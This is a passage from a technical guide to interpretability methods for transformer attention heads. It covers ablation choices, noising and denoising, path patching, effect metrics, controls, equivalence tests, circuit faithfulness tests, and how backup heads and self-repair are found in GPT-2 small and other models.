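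The error would be just as serious with a mean or a resampled value, although Huang tested only zeros. It is easy to miss because the faulty code runs normally and produces a plausible ranking. Huang's remedy is a short automatic test that checks that the intervention changes only the chosen head's slice of the matrix's input and that removing the intervention restores the original output. Li and Janson also intervene before the multiplication, which prevents a fitted constant from adding anything to the residual stream that the head could not have written.

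### Positions and attention patterns

A head produces an output at every token position, and an experimenter can ablate it at all of them or only at the last, where the model gives its answer. In the induction example "a b c a b", the circuit uses the previous-token head's output at "c". Ablating that head only at the final "b" would leave the circuit intact and make an essential head look unnecessary. The same test would also miss an unexplained head that processes the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. Ablation at the last position shows only whether the head's output there matters, so showing that a head is not needed requires ablating it at all positions.

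The start token is a reasonable exception. Li and Janson leave a head's output there unchanged because it is the same for every prompt and because idle heads often attend to that token.

Ablating a head changes the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries and keys, so those heads may attend to different tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe a way to prevent this. They run the intact model and record all its attention weights, then run it again with the head ablated while forcing the other heads to use the recorded weights. The ablation can then change later heads' values, but not where those heads attend.

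Freezing attention patterns during ablation can hide a head's importance. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head acts through the induction head's keys, so with frozen patterns the induction head would still attend to "c" and copy it. Ablating the previous-token head would seem to have no effect, although induction can't work without it. But Aoyama and Wilcox got similar results with frozen and free patterns when they ablated single heads to see how well language models then predicted human reading times.

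Frozen attention patterns are useful for finding out how a head has its effect. They are a poor choice for testing whether unexplained heads are dispensable, because the recorded attention weights come from a run in which those heads were active and may have influenced where other heads attended.

### Whole heads or single connections

Since the residual stream is a sum, each component can be treated as receiving the output of every earlier component through a separate connection. An experimenter can replace a head's output as one later component receives it and leave it unchanged for the rest. The experimenter can even change only the input to a later head's keys and not to its queries or values. Ablating a whole head is equivalent to ablating all its outgoing connections at once. There are many more connections than heads to test. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 80,581 connections in Pythia-410m,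 which has 384 heads.

They also measured how much the choice of unit affects a circuit's score. From their circuits for the copying task, they took the connections that appeared under all five token-frequency conditions. When they kept only these connections and ablated all others, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across five models. They then kept every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one connection in this core, and accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The gap grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. These figures are for a deliberately incomplete core, so they don't show how much the coarser method inflates the score of a full circuit. (The core described earlier is larger, because it also includes connections found under only three or four conditions.)

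When a researcher keeps the explained heads whole and ablates the rest, the explained heads keep connections that are not part of the explanation. Good performance then shows that those heads are enough, but not that they pass information to each other as the explanation describes. Ablating whole heads is the right choice if the question is only whether the unexplained heads matter.

### Patching in both directions

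Activation patching requires a clean prompt, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted prompt that changes something the answer depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run tests something different from copying them the other way.

Noising copies outputs from the corrupted run into the clean run, which shows which outputs the model needs to keep its answer. Denoising copies outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run, which shows which outputs are enough to bring the answer back. If component C is an AND gate with inputs A and B, corrupting either input breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted, so denoising one component at a time finds neither. If C is an OR gate, noising A alone has no effect because B is still clean, but restoring either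 A or B brings the answer back. Noising one head at a time can therefore miss redundant heads, and denoising one head at a time can miss heads that work only in combination.

A restored output also carries the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize", but only because the saved output already reflects what the head did. Similarly, restoring the outputs of all the explained heads can't show that the unexplained ones are unnecessary, since the explained heads computed those outputs with the unexplained heads working. The appropriate test is to put the corrupted outputs of all the unexplained heads into the clean run and let the explained heads recompute theirs.

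Patching in either direction misses what the two prompts share. If both contain examples of the same task, a head that identifies the task may give nearly the same output on each, and patching will then leave its contribution in place. Testing such a head requires a corrupted prompt that hides the task, perhaps by shuffling the answers among the examples. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts with narrow differences for exploration. They recommend a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit, varying everything the explanation covers, such as all the names in the sentences about Mary and John.

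Prompt pairs can also unintentionally restrict the test to certain positions. In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the five tokens that repeat the start of the sequence. The heads' outputs before those tokens are the same for both prompts, so no patch from the corrupted prompt changes the previous-token head's output at the first occurrence of the sequence.

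### Holding part of the model fixed

Path patching can show the route by which a head influences the answer, unlike an ordinary patch, which affects everything downstream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, credits the method to Wang and colleagues and to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

Suppose that head A comes before head B and that corrupting A lowers the logit of the right answer. A may only supply information to B, which produces the answer, or A may contribute to the answer directly while B amplifies A's signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter runs the clean prompt with A's corrupted output but holds B's output at its saved clean value. If the effect disappears, it went through B, but if part of it remains, A also affects the answer without going through B. Holding every later component at its clean value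 leaves only A's direct contribution to the final residual stream.

Testing the single connection from A to B takes two further runs:

1. Run the clean prompt with A's corrupted output, hold every other component before B at its clean value, and save the output that B now computes.
2. Run the clean prompt again with that output in place of B's usual one, and let everything after B respond.

The change in the answer is the effect of A on B alone. Measuring it is useful when removing an unexplained head hurts performance. If the head acts by changing the keys of an induction head, the explanation omits one of the circuit's inputs. If it raises the right answer's logit directly, the model has a second mechanism that the explanation doesn't describe. However, the held components can't respond to the intervention, so the measured effect may differ from the effect of actually removing the head.

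### Matching the method to the claim

*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. Its guidance pairs noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency, and it suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair of prompts is available. Claims about explained and unexplained heads need a few more distinctions:

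| Claim | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The network works with the heads deleted | Zero whole heads at all positions, with attention patterns free | A drop may come only from losing a constant |
| The model doesn't need what the heads compute from the prompt | Fitted constants, or means over many tasks, at all positions | The constants may supply the task or activate spare mechanisms |
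| The model doesn't need the heads for one particular piece of information | Copy their corrupted outputs into the clean run, all together | The test misses whatever the two prompts share |
| Restoring the heads' outputs is enough to recover the answer | Copy their clean outputs into the corrupted run | The saved outputs include the work of earlier heads |
| A head acts only through a given later head | Corrupt the head while holding the later one at its clean value | Held components can't respond as they normally would |
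| The connections in the explanation are enough | Ablate every other connection, not just the other heads | The result still depends on the reference value |

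## Measuring the effect and comparing it with controls

After removing some heads, an experimenter has to measure how much the model's performance changed and decide whether the change is large. Accuracy, the obvious measure, can stay the same even when the model loses most of what the heads contributed.

### Why accuracy can hide an effect

Huang ran GPT-2 small on two tasks. It got the fourth word right 99.5% of the time in the copying task described earlier, but when it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20, it got every sum wrong. Accuracy on the sums can't go any lower, so it can't show whether an ablation does harm. Accuracy on copying can fall, but only when another word overtakes the right one. If an ablation cuts the right word's lead over its closest rival from 3 nats to 0.5, the ablated heads supplied most of the lead, yet the model still gives the right answer.

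Huang compared heads using the log-probability of the right answer, which has no such threshold. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, so it could fall on both tasks.

Accuracy tracks the margin only loosely in the sentences about Mary and John. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them, with an average margin of 3.56. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", the margin fell by about two-thirds, to 1.23, but the model still scored the right name higher 77% of the time.

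Saturation will cause someone looking for important heads to miss a few. It is a bigger problem for someone who claims that heads are not needed, because they will get the result they hope for whether or not the claim is true.

Log-probability also has a ceiling. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, gives the example of a probability rising from 99% to 99.9999%, which adds only 0.01 nats to the log-probability. The study therefore uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which increase by 9.2 nats for the same change. The margin doesn't flatten near certainty either, and with only two possible answers it equals the log-odds.

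But the margin depends only on the logits of the competing answers. In the Mary and John sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and much of the rest goes to words other than the two names. If an ablation lowered the logits of both names equally, the margin would stay the same but the log-probability of the right name would fall. Reporting both measures shows whether an ablation shifts probability from the right name to the other name or makes both less likely.

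Raw probability is harder to interpret, because the same change in logits can move it a lot or hardly at all, depending on where it starts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that when experimenters patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important in probability than in logit difference. (Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference can disagree about which heads matter too, but that is because they measure different abilities.)

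Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploration but consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a result, since people often care whether the model gets the question right. Unchanged accuracy can support the claim that the model still answers correctly without the unexplained heads, but not that those heads contribute nothing.

### Held-out prompts and matched sets

A drop of 0.4 nats means little by itself, because removing almost any heads does some damage. In the pilot by Park and colleagues, removing either set of heads did about the same damage, so a researcher who had tested only one set might have concluded that it was especially important.

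Huang's procedure guards against this and against lucky selection:

1. Split 200 copying prompts into two halves before measuring any head.
2. Zero each of the 144 heads in turn on the first half, and select the five that lower the log-probability most.
3. Measure the effects of those five on the second half.
4. Compare their average effect with that of 1,000 random sets of five, and with that of 1,000 sets from the same layers.
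5. Measure the same heads on an off-target task, here arithmetic, to see whether the damage is specific to copying.

The same-layer control is there because ablating heads in some layers does more damage than ablating heads in others, whatever the task. Three of the selected heads were in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11, so every same-layer set had the same number of heads from each of those layers. Huang excluded the selected heads from these sets and did not repeat a head within a set.

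The table gives the average drop in log-probability, in nats, for GPT-2 small and for DistilGPT2, on which Huang repeated the procedure.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying: random sets | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying: same-layer sets | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying minus arithmetic: selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic: random sets | 0.011 | 0.023 |

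In GPT-2 small, the selected heads had an effect of 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). No control set of either kind had as large an effect. Huang computed p as (k + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of control sets and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the selected heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 sets. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

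These are averages of single-head effects, and Huang never removed the five heads together. The controls are averages of the same kind, so once the experimenter has the 144 separate effects, drawing another control set needs no further runs of the model. However, averaging single-head effects can't detect redundancy among the heads.

The evidence that the five heads matter for copying in particular is weak. Their effect on arithmetic was about 0.27 nats, and their effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger. Random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large often enough to give p = 0.078. In the one larger run that Huang had committed in advance to reporting, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The difference was clear in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001).

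Arithmetic was also a poor choice of off-target task. GPT-2 small can't add, so a lower log-probability for the right sum doesn't reflect a loss of arithmetic ability. The model could just be assigning less probability to numbers in general. A better comparison would be a task that the model does well without copying from the prompt.

### The most damaging heads were not the induction heads

None of the five heads Huang selected is among the induction heads that two other sources identify in GPT-2 small, although copying the fourth word is a textbook case of induction. Huang's five were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, where 1.3 means head 3 of layer 1 and both counts start from 0. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lists the induction heads as 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. Wang and colleagues had identified 5.5 and 6.9, along with two less clear-cut ones, 5.8 and 5.9.

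Head 0.10 comes closest to a match. In the circuit for Mary and John, it is a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head, which attends from a repeated name to its first occurrence, but it did not show this pattern on random tokens.

Four of Huang's five selected heads are in the first two layers, where a head's output can affect nearly everything that follows. That would explain why removing them also hurt arithmetic. Using zeros to remove the heads may also have inflated these effects. The induction heads may have scored lower because they can compensate for one another. Huang does not claim that the selected heads carry out induction.

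Removing heads together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang fixed GPT-2 small's five induction heads at their mean outputs, which removed 60.8% of the model's improvement on repeated random tokens. Wang had also grouped the model's heads by how strongly their weights connect them, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Fixing the whole group removed 94.7% of the improvement, while fixing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% across five sets. With only five control sets, Huang's formula can't give a p below 1/6, but that matters little when the gap is this wide. The other 25 heads in the group had almost no effect individually, so ranking heads by the effect of removing each one would miss them.

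*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar control. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, and left a 3-billion-parameter model somewhat above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had a small or negligible effect. These heads are a sample of those that induction doesn't explain, so the control is also a small test of whether the unexplained heads matter. It shows that the models can still do the task without a few of them when all the rest are intact.

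Matched controls are uninformative when the set under test is most of the model, as the unexplained heads usually are. For the Mary and John circuit, a random set as large as the 118 unexplained heads would include about 21 of the 26 explained ones, so removing it would destroy the circuit. The experimenter can instead keep only the 26 explained heads and compare the model's performance with that from keeping only random sets of 26 from the same layers. This shows whether the explained heads are a better choice than others, but whether they are enough depends on how close their performance comes to the full model's.

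### Showing that an effect is absent

The claim that heads are not needed means that removing them has no effect, or none that matters. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it only looks for evidence against the assumption of no effect, and it may find none simply because there were too few prompts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, also points out the opposite problem, that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

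An equivalence test assumes that an effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a tolerance δ, the largest effect that would still count as negligible. Let μ be the average drop in the margin when the heads are removed. The researcher runs one-sided tests of two hypotheses, μ ≥ δ and μ ≤ −δ, and declares the effect negligible only if both are rejected. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for μ to lie between −δ and δ. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies this rule, with a tolerance of 0.03, to the difference between two methods of reading information from a model's activations.

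The upper limit is enough to support the claim that the model does at least as well without the heads, since an improvement wouldn't contradict it. The claim that the heads contribute nothing needs both limits, because a head that makes the right answer less likely also has an effect.

Suppose that an intact model has an average margin of 4 nats, and that researchers agree beforehand to ignore a change of less than 0.2 nats, or 5%. They ablate all the unexplained heads, and the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. Here are three invented results:

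| Result | Prompts | Mean drop | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.79 | Not significant | Undecided |
| B | 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | Significant | Negligible |
| C | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | Significant | Too large to ignore |

A researcher who relied on the ordinary test would get results A and B backwards. Result A is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of almost a fifth of the margin. Result B shows that the heads have an effect smaller than the tolerance. If the true effect were zero, the researchers would need about 480 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that it was negligible.

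Whether a difference in loss counts as negligible depends on the tolerance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models in which a router sends each token to some of many subnetworks. With a tolerance of 0.02 in loss, 5 of 10 pairs of routing designs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 did. The comparison also included a different kind of router as a case that should fail the equivalence test. Its loss was lower by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so it failed at 0.03 but would have passed at 0.05, the loosest tolerance in the paper. Researchers testing unexplained heads could run the same check by removing one head that they know matters. If the effect of removing it also counts as negligible, the tolerance is too loose.

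If researchers didn't set a tolerance beforehand, they can still report the smallest one their data would have satisfied, which is 0.79 nats for result A and 0.13 nats for result B. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such numbers as exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out anything larger, and not as proof of equivalence. It counts one comparison, with a bound of 0.427 standard deviations, as inconclusive because nobody would have accepted so large a tolerance in advance. Small effects can add up, so a claim about all the unexplained heads needs a tolerance for ablating them together, not one for each head.

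Result B has another weakness. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, about half the prompts changed by more than 1 nat, some for the better and some for the worse. The average hides this. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, avoid the cancellation by taking the absolute change on each prompt before averaging:

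average unexplained effect = mean over x of |L_ablated(x) − L_intact(x)|

where L is the loss on prompt x. A large value on some prompts may mean that the model uses a different mechanism for them.

Sometimes an experimenter wants the cancellation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. Some components favour common words, which helps on some prompts and hurts on others. If the dataset also includes prompts for the smaller animal, the contributions of these components average out, and the remaining effect more closely reflects knowledge about animals.

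They also warn that percentages can mislead. They calculate the "proportion explained" as 1 minus the ratio of the unexplained effect to the effect of replacing everything in the model. A confident model that has to answer on the basis of another prompt can have an enormous loss, which makes any explanation look good. If the unexplained effect is 0.5 nats and the total effect is 10, the explanation scores 95%. It scores only 28% when the unexplained effect is instead divided by 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing between two answers.

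### The tests of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues wrote three tests for circuits and applied them to the two hand-built circuits and to four circuits from trained models, which handle induction, the Mary and John sentences, year ranges and Python docstrings. Their circuits consist of connections between components, so a connection that the explanation doesn't use is outside the circuit even if it belongs to an explained head. Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and s is the score on a prompt, such as the margin.

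**Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other:

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < ε

with ε = 0.1. The statistic is the distance between ½ and the share of prompts on which the circuit wins. All four circuits from trained models failed. The induction circuit beat its model on 3% of prompts, the year circuit on 7%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the Mary and John circuit on 24%. The hand-built circuits match their models exactly, so there were no wins to count, and Shi and colleagues treat the null as true for them.

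This test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.001 nats lower on every prompt would fail, and one that did far better on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass. A circuit also passes unless the data rule out a win rate between 40% and 60%, which is harder to do with fewer prompts. With 20 prompts, a circuit that won only 5 times would pass (p = 0.13), while one that won 50 times out of 200 would fail. To demonstrate equivalence, a researcher would instead have to show that a confidence interval for the win rate lay entirely between 40% and 60%.

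**Independence** is the most direct test of whether the components outside the circuit still carry information about the task. The null hypothesis is again that the remaining network's score on a prompt is independent of the full model's. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. They compute HSIC for the two lists of scores, then recompute it after each of many random shuffles of one list, so that the paired scores no longer come from the same prompts. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real pairing.

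The two hand-built circuits passed with p = 1.000, and the induction circuit passed with p = 0.669. The docstring circuit and the Mary and John circuit failed with p = 0.01, and the year circuit failed with p rounding to 0.000. The HSIC rounded to 0.001 for the induction, docstring, and Mary and John circuits, so the induction circuit's pass doesn't mean that its measured dependence was much weaker. Shi and colleagues also ablated the induction model with zeros, but used activations from altered prompts for the docstring, Mary and John, and year models. The zeros may have damaged the rest of the network so badly that its scores were no longer related to anything.

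Passing the test doesn't prove independence, and even true independence would not show that the outside components are useless. If they gave every prompt the same high score, they would do the task perfectly and still pass, because a constant is independent of everything. A failure may only mean that some prompts, perhaps those with common names, are easier for both networks. The average score of the network without the circuit should therefore be reported next to the p-value. If that average is at chance and the scores are unrelated, there is much stronger evidence that the outside components are useless, though the test would still miss components that need the circuit's output to help.

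**Minimality** concerns the circuit's own connections. For each connection e, Shi and colleagues measure how much the circuit's score changes without it:

δ(e, C) = mean over x of |s(C(x)) − s(C without e, on x)|

For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the newly added connections and measure the change in the same way. The null hypothesis is that the connection e matters more than at least 90% of these random additions. The test statistic is the share of random additions that matter less than e. Rejecting the null hypothesis for any connection means that the circuit contains something unnecessary.

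The hand-built circuits and the induction circuit passed, and the year circuit and the Mary and John circuit failed. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year circuit's connections and a fifth of the Mary and John circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. They report in the main text that the docstring circuit passed, but this contradicts their appendix, where only the induction and hand-built circuits passed and fewer than half of the docstring connections differed significantly from the random ones.

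A pass means the test found no unnecessary connection. Because Shi and colleagues test many connections, they demand stronger evidence for each rejection, which makes passing easier. The test also assumes that randomly added connections are useless. If some of these help, useful connections in the circuit may look unnecessary by comparison.

Anyone who looks up these results should know that the caption of the main results table has its symbols reversed. It defines a tick as a rejected null and a cross as a retained one. But the induction circuit has a tick for independence with p = 0.669, which is nowhere near a rejection, and the appendix explicitly counts retaining that null as a pass. The hand-built circuits have ticks throughout, although they satisfy all three nulls. A tick must therefore mean a pass, with the null retained:

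| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built: sequence reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hand-built: token proportions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year ranges | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Disputed |

Two further tests use random circuits as controls, and in these a circuit passes if the null hypothesis is rejected. The sufficiency test compares the components that are kept, which is the comparison needed to test a large unexplained set. The Mary and John circuit and the year circuit were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large. But the Mary and John circuit and the year circuit failed all three stricter tests, so a circuit can be far better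 than a random selection while components outside it still carry information about the task.

In the other test, removing any of the four circuits harmed faithfulness more than removing random sets of connections of the same size from outside the circuit. But when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, removing the Mary and John circuit or the year circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when the replacements were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by, especially when the replacements come from altered prompts.

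## Finding backup heads

Ablating one head at a time can miss a head that contributes only when another one fails, such as head B in the constructed backup model. The best-documented real case is in GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John.

### From a repeated name to an answer

Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced how the model passes over the repeated name, "John", and outputs the other one in three steps:

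1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second "John" and write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream.
2. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word. They pick up this information and pass on a signal that lowers the next heads' attention to "John".
3. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) therefore attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

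To check that the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the heads' OV matrices. The input name had one of the five highest output logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Ablating all three name movers should therefore have ruined the model's performance, but the margin fell by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then repeated their search in the ablated model for heads that directly affect the answer, and found several that had barely affected it before the ablation. They chose eight as "backup name movers", using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary and leaving out heads that already had another role. In the intact model, four of the eight attend and copy much as name movers do, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

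*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with zeros as the reference value and measured the heads separately and together. With the model intact, the margin on the paper's prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

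Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, while for random sets of eleven heads the two figures are about equal. Ablating the backup heads does 0.30 of damage while the name movers are working and 1.02 once the name movers are removed.

The backups accounted for only part of the recovery. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group adds directly to the margin. When ablation removed the name movers' contribution of 2.52, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. These other heads thus compensated for slightly more of the loss than the eight backups did. They include the two heads that normally count against the right name. Wang and colleagues found that both counted against it less after the ablation, and that one began to count in its favor.

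Single ablations can also miss heads that are active all along if the measure is accuracy. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of these cases no single ablation would have changed the answer. But single ablations still lowered the margin, which ablating a fully dormant backup would not do.

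### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts about facts and ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with the total effect of ablating it. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although it should be at least as large because ablation also disturbs later layers.

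The difference arose because a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and later MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small has backups because of dropout during training. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

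Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Researchers have found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

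Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation step (LayerNorm, in GPT-2) rather than from another head or MLP. Before the transformer computes its logits, this step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the step divides by a smaller number and everything else that supports the right answer contributes more to the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

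Erasure accounts for another part. Suppose that a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Attention heads can also erase contributions in this way. Rushing and Nanda credit *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) with showing that this explains part of the backup behaviour in the Mary and John circuit.

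Cancellation between layers is also common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when the previous layer wrote more. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern probably doesn't explain its backup heads.

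### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by measuring effects on two particular names. Gong and colleagues propose a more general procedure, conditional co-ablation, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The researcher supplies a set S of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers. The method then ranks every other head u by how much the effect of ablating it grows when S is already ablated.

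Let z(K) be the model's logits when the heads in K are ablated. The effect of u in the intact model, and its effect after the removal of S, are

δ(u) = z(∅) − z({u})

δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})

and the score is the difference in their sizes:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

Each δ is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. For such a list v, the size is

E[v] = mean over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ

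where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i. This is a variance weighted by probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged and counts as zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. A head that matters equally before and after the removal of S also scores zero, however important it is.

**Why the intact model may not be enough.** Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head until something else fails. In their construction, q is 1 while the heads in S work and 0 when they are ablated, b is the backup's activity, and w is a direction in the logits:

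logits = base + [q + (1 − q) b] w

When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any b, so ablating the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect. The same is true of an irrelevant head, which doesn't appear in the formula. If the backup and the irrelevant head have the same activity, any score computed from a head's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect must rate them equally. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, and ablating the backup removes w.

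The proof shows that such a case can exist, and it applies to scores that treat each head separately. It doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model by comparing heads with one another or by looking at where they attend.

**Interactions.** The constructed backup model from earlier shows what the method measures. It has a margin of 10. Ablating the copying head A2 costs 1, ablating its backup B costs 0, and ablating both costs 10. The interaction between two heads is the joint cost minus the separate costs:

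I(A2, B) = 10 − 1 − 0 = 9

Once A2 has been ablated, ablating B reduces performance by a further 10 − 1 = 9, which is the reduction from ablating B in the intact model (0) plus the interaction (9).

For a larger set S, the effect of u after S is removed equals its effect in the intact model plus its interactions with every non-empty subset of S. For the three name movers, there are seven interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs, and one with all three. The equation is exact and doesn't assume that the model is linear. Conditional co-ablation measures the total without calculating the seven terms, but it can't separate them, and terms with opposite signs may cancel.

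Interactions also affect ordinary activation patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the results of noising and denoising a head differ by exactly the interaction between that head and the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, noising misses the backup name movers because of this interaction. Denoising gives duplicate-token and previous-token heads scores near zero, because their output is useful only when other heads are active too. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15, so changing the direction of patching does not replace removing heads together.

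Not counting one run of the intact model, the method takes one run with S ablated and two runs per candidate, or 283 runs over the prompts for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately would take 567. With 48 prompts, a full scan took about 6 seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The method can't find S, so the user must supply it. Supplying one of the three name movers worked as well as supplying all three, but adding four heads from outside the circuit made the ranking much worse.

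### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues compared rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score can reach a high AUC just by favouring late layers. The last column removes that advantage.

| Ranking | AUC, all candidates | AUC, last three layers only |
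|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation, intact model | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Best gradient-based score, intact model | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 | Not reported |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Being active on the same prompts as the name movers | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention from the last word to "Mary" | 0.96 | 0.788 |

The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 shows how poorly separate scores from the intact model find these backups. The last two rows also use only the intact model and do about as well as conditional co-ablation over all candidates, so the intact model does contain some evidence of which heads are the real backups. But those two scores are much worse at finding backups among late heads. Even the best AUC is less impressive than it sounds, because only 8 of the 141 candidates count as backups. The top eight heads in the conditional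 ranking include four of them, and the top twenty include about six.

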